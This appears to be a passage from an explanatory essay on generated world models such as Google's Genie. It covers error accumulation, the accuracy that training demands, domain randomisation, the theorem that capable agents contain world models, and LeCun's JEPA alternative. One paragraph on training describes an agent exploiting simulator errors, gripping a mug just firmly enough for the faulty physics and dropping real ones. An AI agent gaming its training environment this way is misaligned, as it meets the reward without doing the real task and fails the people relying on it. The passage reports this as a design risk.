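These errors become more serious the longer a world runs. In the earlier example, 1,440 frames that were each right with probability 0.999 gave a 24 per cent chance of a flawless minute. A tenfold cut in the error rate, to a probability of 0.9999 per frame, raises that chance to $0.9999^{1440}$, or about 87 per cent. Over a ten-minute session, however, the chance of no errors falls back to 24 per cent.

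That calculation treats errors as independent, but they may come in bursts, for example when the user turns quickly. If the same number of bad frames came in groups of ten, errors would start a tenth as often, and the chance of a flawless minute would rise from 24 to about 87 per cent. One error can also lead to a worse one, as when a slightly bent table leg becomes more bent in later frames. Li and colleagues explain that the models in the pendulum study were trained only on correct past frames but then had to continue from their own output, including its mistakes. Liu and colleagues added noise to past positions, which is one way to prepare a model for such mistakes.

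Memory changes the sum because it allows repairs. Suppose a vase vanishes by mistake. A model that still has earlier frames with the vase in them can put it back. If a correct frame is followed by an error with probability $e$, and the model repairs an existing error with probability $r$ per frame, the share of wrong frames settles at

$$\frac{e}{e+r}.$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $r = 0.05$, this is about 2 per cent. Without repairs, the room would on average be wrong in 47 per cent of the minute's frames. The chance of a flawless minute is 24 per cent with or without repairs, because memory shortens each error but doesn't prevent the first one. However, the mistake also enters the memory. If the vase stays missing for 30 seconds, half of a one-minute memory shows a room without it, and a repair becomes less likely.

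*WorldRoamBench* measured what happens to Genie 3 in practice. It gives these first-person scores, out of 100, for sessions of different lengths:

| | Up to 15 seconds | 15 to 30 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of places | 80.1 | 72.2 | 61.8 |
| Following actions | 77.3 | 74.4 | 77.2 |
| Visual quality | 68.0 | 66.1 | 64.5 |

In longer sessions, Genie 3 responded to the controls about as well as in short ones and looked only slightly worse, but it was much less likely to show the same place when the user returned to it. The average memory score across all 12 models fell more than Genie 3's, from 65 to 41. The benchmark did not measure physics at different session lengths. Google lists drift among the limits of Genie 4 too.

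### How accurate a world needs to be

Whether such errors matter depends on what the world is for. Suppose a robot lifts a mug of mass $m$ between two fingers, each pressing with force $N$. Friction holds the mug if $2\mu N \ge mg$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is the strength of gravity. The fingers therefore need a force of at least

$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu}.$$

For a 400-gram mug and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the required force is 3.9 newtons. If friction in a generated world were 25 per cent too high, 3.1 newtons would be enough.

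For entertainment, this error doesn't matter. Viewers are more likely to notice a mug that changes colour or disappears.

For testing, the error has to be small compared with the differences between the agents. If one robot squeezes a mug with 3 newtons and another with 6, the first drops it and the second holds it, both in the generated world and in reality. If they squeeze with 3.5 and 4.5 newtons, both hold the mug in the generated world but only the second would hold a real one, so the first would wrongly pass the test.

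Training needs the most accuracy because it rewards an agent for exploiting the model's errors. A robot that earns points for a gentle grip will reduce its force to just above 3.1 newtons, where the simulated mug is about to slip, and will then drop every real mug of this kind. The model's error must be smaller than the robot's safety margin, but training for efficiency removes that margin. Walking through a shop needs less accuracy, since an error of a few centimetres rarely affects whether an agent finds the right shelf.

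### Whether variety can make up for errors

Supporters of generated worlds can reply that no single world has to be exact if the agent trains in enough different ones. Robot researchers already use this idea in ordinary simulators and call it *domain randomisation*. If the robot practises in worlds with friction coefficients of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, holding the mug takes 4.9, 3.9 and 3.3 newtons respectively. A robot that has to succeed in all three learns to use 4.9 newtons, which also holds the real mug, and it would learn the same grip without the middle world, the only accurate one.

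The method works if the range includes the real value or covers only more difficult conditions. If the coefficients were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the robot would learn to use 3.3 newtons and would still drop the mug, however many worlds it had practised in. So developers need to be able to set the physics of generated worlds, or at least know how widely it varies.

*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current video generators by giving them a picture and a prompt that specified gravity, friction or starting speed. The gravity in each video was estimated by running the same scene in a simulator at different settings until the motion matched. The requested gravity and the gravity in the videos were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.13 and 0.16. Even MiniMax-H3, the model with the lowest gravity error, made objects fall as if gravity were 11.8 metres per second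 squared, which is stronger than Earth's, when the prompt asked for the Moon's 1.6.

The models also struggled when a small change should have reversed the outcome. In one scene, a fast book tips a can onto a shelf and a slower one does not. The best model got both outcomes right in at most 42 per cent of such pairs, counting only results the team could judge.

A model's errors fell after extra training on simulated videos with known settings, even for types of interaction that the training had left out. Developers might eventually be able to request a slippery floor and get one. For now, prompts for a thousand different kitchens could produce rooms that look different but have much the same friction.

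Genie's variety is more useful for tasks that depend on appearance and layout. An agent that has searched 1,000 generated shops may learn not to rely on the colour of the counter, and slightly wrong friction would hardly affect its search. Kang's experiment with falling objects offers some indirect support, since a video model trained on more combinations made far fewer errors on new combinations. However, the experiment did not train an agent, and all the training videos came from a simulator with correct physics.

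## Whether general AI needs a world model

Errors in Genie's physics make it a worse training ground, but they don't settle whether AGI needs a model of the physical world in the first place. In the interviews he gave around the launch of Project Genie, Demis Hassabis argued that it does. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Text leaves out much of how things move, fit together and affect one another.
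2. A general agent has to plan in the physical world.
3. Planning means predicting what different actions would lead to.
4. A general agent therefore needs a model of the physical world, and can't get all of it from text.

The first step matters less if AI systems can learn enough physics from images and ordinary video. The second is doubtful if AGI only has to do cognitive tasks. The third seems the least doubtful, and other researchers at Google DeepMind have proved something close to it.

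### A proof about capable agents

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent machine needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model and the machine can always look again. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examined that view mathematically.

The theorem covers environments simpler than a real kitchen. The number of possible states is finite, the agent can get from any state to any other, the odds of each change stay the same over time, and the agent sees everything. The agent's goal may be a chain of sub-goals ("reach the machine, open the panel, replace the part") or a choice between several chains. The number of sub-goals in the longest chain is the goal's depth, $n$. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the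 best possible agent would complete a task 80 per cent of the time, this agent must complete it at least 72 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues proved that an outsider can recover a model of the environment just by giving such an agent goals and watching its choices. Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in one state leads to another state, and let $\hat P$ be the outsider's estimate. Then

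$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method works like a series of bets. Suppose each time a robot nudges a cup, it has a 0.3 chance of tipping it over, and the robot then sets the cup upright again. The outsider doesn't know this number and lets the robot choose between pressing a green button and then tipping the cup at most $k$ times in 50 nudges, or pressing a red button and then tipping it more than $k$ times. The robot can't influence how a nudge turns out, so it should press the button for the likelier result. Red is the better choice when $k$ is 14, with a 55 per cent chance of success, and green is better when $k$ is 15, with 57 per cent. From where the robot switches, the outsider can infer that about 15 nudges in 50 tip the cup, which gives the probability of 0.3.

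A robot with a $\delta$ of 0.1 has to switch at exactly the same point, since the wrong button would leave it with less than 90 per cent of the best available chance. With a $\delta$ of 0.3, it might switch one nudge early or late, which would make the estimate slightly worse. The robot doesn't have to calculate a probability in either case, but it could not press the right button for every $k$ unless its policy contained that information.

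For a change with a probability of 0.5, an agent with a $\delta$ of 0.1 and goals of depth 51, the largest possible error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{50 \times 0.9}} \approx 0.105.$$

The estimate would fall between about 0.39 and 0.61. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would require goals more than 5,500 sub-goals deep. For a rare event, such as an accident with a probability of 0.001, the error could be as large as 0.0067, more than six times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard and have almost no information about rare accidents, which are what Waymo most wants its cars to practise.

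Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need such a model. Its choices may show that pulling the cup is safer than pushing it, but not how safe either is.

The researchers then trained agents in small random environments with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition. Even so, the recovered world models became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals, so the result doesn't seem to require near-perfect agents.

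In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and choose some actions at random, which is closer to the situation of a robot in a kitchen. An agent that acts at random still has to learn about its environment, though the model an outsider can recover is less accurate.

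The new theorems are a clear advance on a 1970 theorem that people often cite for the same idea. Richens and colleagues point out that, under the older theorem, a policy could count as a model even if it took the same action in every state. For example, a heater that never switches off might count as a model of the room.

### Why the theorem doesn't call for Genie

This is strong support for the third step of Hassabis's argument, but it gives almost no support to building a video simulator.

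The model that Richens and colleagues recover lists the probabilities of moving between states. A state can be as simple as "cup upright" or "cup on its side", without an image. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a world model does not have to capture every aspect of an environment.

The theorem also holds regardless of how the agent learned. A developer could train an agent by trial and error, with no separate predictor, and the agent would contain a model by the time it was good enough. Richens and colleagues still see a case for building the model in deliberately, because if an agent has to learn one anyway, developers may as well have a version they can inspect and plan with. That is sensible engineering advice, but the theorem doesn't show that building the model in is necessary.

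The theorem shows that a capable agent must contain a world model, but not that an accurate model is enough to make an agent capable. Even if Genie simulated the world perfectly, something else would have to decide what to do in it.

The world model only has to cover the environment in which the agent is capable. An agent that could handle any accounting task would contain a model of ledgers and tax rules, but might contain nothing about physical objects such as cups.

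An earlier result by Richens and Tom Everitt, from 2024, is closer to Google DeepMind's argument for varied worlds. It shows that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its surroundings must have learned what causes what. Suppose a kettle's light and its heating element always come on together. An agent can treat the light as the cause of the heat and never go wrong in that kitchen, but in another where the bulb has blown, it will keep waiting for the light. Practice in many kitchens could teach the agent that the switch controls both, provided cause and effect work correctly in the generated kitchens. The tests against the Unity engine suggest that simulating cause and effect is one of Genie's weaknesses.

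### Yann LeCun's objection to predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, agrees that AI needs a world model but thinks generating pictures is the wrong way to get one. He left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). His new company, AMI Labs, launched in March 2026.

He is harder on language models than Hassabis is. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers them a dead end. In a lecture that Goldman quotes, he said that they seem smart because they handle language well but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". ZDNet Korea reported that in Seoul in October 2026 he acknowledged AI's achievements in coding and mathematics, but said it still could not understand and control physical surroundings well enough. He also said that robots and self-driving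 cars would not become reliable just by imitating huge amounts of recorded behaviour.

LeCun's alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. A simple frame predictor $f$ takes the current picture $x_t$ and an action $a_t$, and training reduces its error in the next picture:

$$\| f(x_t, a_t) - x_{t+1} \|^2.$$

A JEPA first uses an encoder, $E$, to turn each picture into a compact set of numbers. Its predictor, $g$, then has to get only those numbers right:

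$$\| g(E(x_t), a_t) - E(x_{t+1}) \|^2.$$

In a video of a car passing a tree on a windy day, nobody can predict where each leaf will be a second later. If the leaves cover 30 times as much of the picture as the car, most of the frame predictor's error comes from the leaves, and training goes mostly toward predicting them. A JEPA's encoder can discard the leaves and keep the car's position and speed.

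The encoder could also leave everything out by turning every picture into the same numbers. The predictor would then always be right, but the model would be useless. Designers of JEPAs therefore add a rule that forces different scenes to have different numbers.

To plan, a robot can encode a picture of its goal, such as a cup on a shelf, as numbers and try out many series of actions in the model. It then chooses the series whose predicted numbers are closest to those of the goal, without generating an image of the cup.

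Supporters of video models have a partial answer to the point about leaves. A generator such as Genie 2 only has to produce a plausible arrangement of leaves, not the true one. It still uses a lot of computing power on them, but it also keeps details that may matter later. For example, the stripes on a cup become relevant if someone asks for the striped one, and an encoder that has discarded them can't recover them.

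JEPA also can't replace Genie as a place to practise. A robot policy that needs camera images can't train on the numbers a JEPA predicts, and neither people nor other companies' agents can explore them. LeCun's criticism therefore applies mainly to Hassabis's hope that what Genie learns will one day make a general system like Gemini more capable, and less to using generated worlds to train and test agents.

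### What JEPAs could do by late 2026

The best published figures come from *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026). LeWAM is a JEPA that learns to predict and act together, so one model can either respond immediately or plan ahead. Compared with earlier JEPAs that plan from images, it raised the success rate on tasks involving contact with objects from 28.6 to 89.7 per cent. On long tasks the rate rose from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent, and planning was 32.3 times as fast. LeWAM was also competitive with established methods at imitating demonstrations, in simulation and on physical robots.

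That is rapid progress, but the large gains are over other JEPAs, so they don't show that predicting compact numbers works better than predicting pixels. Showing that would require a comparison with a video model trained on the same data. LeWAM also still failed more than half of the long tasks, where planning should help most.

Long tasks were also the main difficulty discussed in a talk by Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs, which Kim Dong-won (2026) covered in ZDNet Korea's *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs gives robots the ability to predict the future*. Garrido described an earlier study in which a robot arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. The arm never succeeded when the system planned the whole movement at once, but it succeeded 70 per cent of the time when one world model chose intermediate goals, such as reaching the object, and a second worked out the movements for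 each. Garrido said that longer tasks still need more computing power and let errors build up, as they do in Genie. He also thought finding ways to use predictions in real work now mattered more than making them slightly better.

Tech Times reported that research papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported the idea behind JEPA but found current models brittle. According to the university newsletter article *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (NYU CDS, 2026), LeCun has since helped develop a world model that corrects itself while planning, for example when an object is lighter than expected.

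LeCun and Randall Balestriero make the boldest claim, in a study they posted online on 29 October. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, reports their conclusion that a small, well-trained model can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If this holds up, size alone won't give language models a good picture of the world. But a better picture is useful only to an agent that can act on it, and Garrido described that step as unfinished.

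### World models inside language models

Language models may already have world models of their own. *The Sequence Knowledge #838* (TheSequence, 2026) gives a popular version of this argument, claiming that a model has to simulate gravity and the height of a tree to continue the words "The apple fell from the". The example is weak because "tree" often follows those words, and a model could learn that without modeling how things fall.

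Experiments that look inside models are more persuasive. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They then trained a much simpler program, called a *probe*, to work out from the model's internal numbers which squares held which discs, and it succeeded. When the team altered those numbers as if a disc had changed colour, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, so the model was evidently using something like a board. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that larger language models also encode roughly where cities are.

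Richens and colleagues cite both studies, but they distinguish representing the current state of an environment from predicting how it will change. A robot can't use a map of the kitchen alone to predict what will happen if it pulls the tablecloth. They also warn that a probe may compute some of the information it appears to extract, so it is hard to be sure how much was in the model. Their theorem avoids this problem because it relies only on an agent's behavior. It implies that if a language model can reliably complete many kinds of long tasks in an environment, it contains a model of that environment, whatever data it was trained on.

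The evidence is weaker for the physical world. Garrido argued that a language model can explain gravity and mass but has trouble predicting exactly how a given object will move. The transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law showed that a model can make good predictions without the underlying rule. Before its extra training, the small Gemini model behind SIMA 2 failed almost every task in 3D games.

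This last result also complicates the first step of Hassabis's argument, that text leaves out too much. Gemini had learned from images as well as text but still couldn't act. It lacked practice at connecting what it saw with what it did. SIMA 2 got most of that practice from recordings of people playing ordinary games.

### Hard theorems and miscounted mugs

By November 2026, AI systems that work mainly with language and symbols had reached the forefront of mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two examples. One is a reported formalisation, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The other is formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how liquids and gases flow.

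Neither achievement required a generated world. This is a difficulty for Hassabis's claim that understanding the physical world is essential to AGI because it makes long-term planning possible. Writing a long proof also takes planning, since a step may only become useful hundreds of lines later. At least one kind of long-range planning is therefore possible without a physical simulator.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, however. The rules never change, nothing is hidden, and a program can check each step with almost no computation. An AI that tries a bad step in Lean gets an error message and can try another, whereas a robot that drops a glass can't undo the mistake. By the reasoning of Richens and colleagues, a system that is good at long proofs probably does contain a model, but one of how each step changes what remains to be proved.

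Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and put them to 18 models. The best five gave the right answer 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variations of a question, their average score fell to 85.8 per cent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

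A system that can prove theorems but miscounts mugs does seem to be missing something, but the missing ability is seeing rather than predicting. Counting mugs in a still picture doesn't require foreseeing movement or the result of an action. Only 16 of the 544 questions, about 3 per cent, test basic physics, gravity and whether objects continue to exist when hidden.

The figure of 73 per cent also depends on which questions are in the test. If 60 per cent of them were visual, for instance, models would have been wrong about 1.8 times as often on visual questions as on the others. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it concentrates on known weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another new test of perception, includes tracking and spatial understanding, which are closer to what a world model needs. Its questions were also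 selected to keep it difficult for current models, so neither test measures how often models fail in everyday use.

Training on video might still improve a model's visual understanding. A system that generates video of a table of mugs has to keep the number of mugs the same from frame to frame, and that skill could carry over to counting them. Google could test this by training a copy of Gemini further to predict video, then giving it and the original the same visual questions. It has published no such comparison. When SIMA 2 was trained to act in virtual worlds, its scores in coding, mathematics and science fell.

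### TechRadar's complaint about the AGI label

Four days after Google announced Genie 4, the technology site TechRadar published an opinion piece by Eric Hal Schwartz, *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*. The rest of the headline reads "creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean AI understands the real one". Schwartz admired the technology but objected that Google seemed unable to announce an impressive achievement without bringing AGI into it.

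Google's best reply is that Genie doesn't have to understand anything. Pilots learn from flight simulators, which don't understand flying. The sentences Schwartz quotes are about exploring realistic environments and training agents in them, so any understanding would have to develop in the agents.

Jack Parker-Holder's ambitions for Genie 3 rested on the same idea. According to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025), he hoped for a "Move 37 moment" for agents with bodies. Move 37 was an unexpected, brilliant move that AlphaGo made in a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. An agent with unlimited worlds to practise in might likewise discover methods that nobody had shown it.

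This reply answers the headline, but Google has not shown that skills learned in Genie's worlds carry over to anywhere else. Engineers check flight simulators against real aircraft, and AlphaGo practised under the exact rules of Go, so a move that worked in practice would also work in a match. In Genie's worlds, a new way to lift a box might be a discovery, or it might exploit an error in the simulated physics.

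Google could also reply that Genie does understand something. In a Google interview, the Genie team says that a model "learns a representation of the world" by predicting how an environment responds to an agent. That is probably true to a degree, but a representation can be good in some ways and poor in others. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a visitor to a generated castle who turns a corner, comes back and finds an extra tower. A model could make that mistake and still draw perfect reflections in the moat.

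Schwartz's criticism is strongest against Google's wording, which mentions AGI alongside a promise of agents that work in the physical world. Building those agents would be a step toward AGI only if AGI includes physical work.

### Whether AGI has to include physical skill

The definitions of AGI in use at the leading companies give different answers.

| Definition | Does it require physical skill? | What kind of world model it calls for |
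|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Competent level: median human performance on most cognitive tasks | No | Enough knowledge of objects and space to reason about them |
| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most economically valuable work | Only if "most" can't be reached through office work | Depends on how much of the work is physical |
| Hassabis in January 2026: every human cognitive ability, and physical intelligence as well | Yes | An accurate model of how bodies and objects move |

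Under the first definition, AGI still needs to know something about the physical world. For example, working out whether a sofa will fit round the bend in a staircase is a cognitive task about physical objects. But an AI could answer by writing a short program to do the geometry, much as Gemini 4 Argon built a copy of a pedal bin in a conventional physics engine. A system that can build a suitable simulator when it needs one may not need a general world model. It would still have to see the staircase correctly, so the errors in Humanity's First Exam may be a more serious obstacle to this kind of AGI than the lack of a world model like Genie.

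Under Hassabis's definition, the case for a physical world model is very strong. A robot with an athlete's skill has to predict where a ball will be when its hand arrives, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests that the robot would contain such a model even if nobody had tried to build one. It could have learned the model from generated worlds, a JEPA, a physics engine or years of real practice.

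The definition of AGI also affects whether AGI or a good world model comes first. If AGI is purely cognitive and good at AI research, it could help to invent the world models that robots need. A good model of the physical world would then be a product of AGI, and Genie would not have been a step toward AGI. Hassabis allowed for something like this at Davos when he said that world models might have to work if self-improvement did not deliver on its own.
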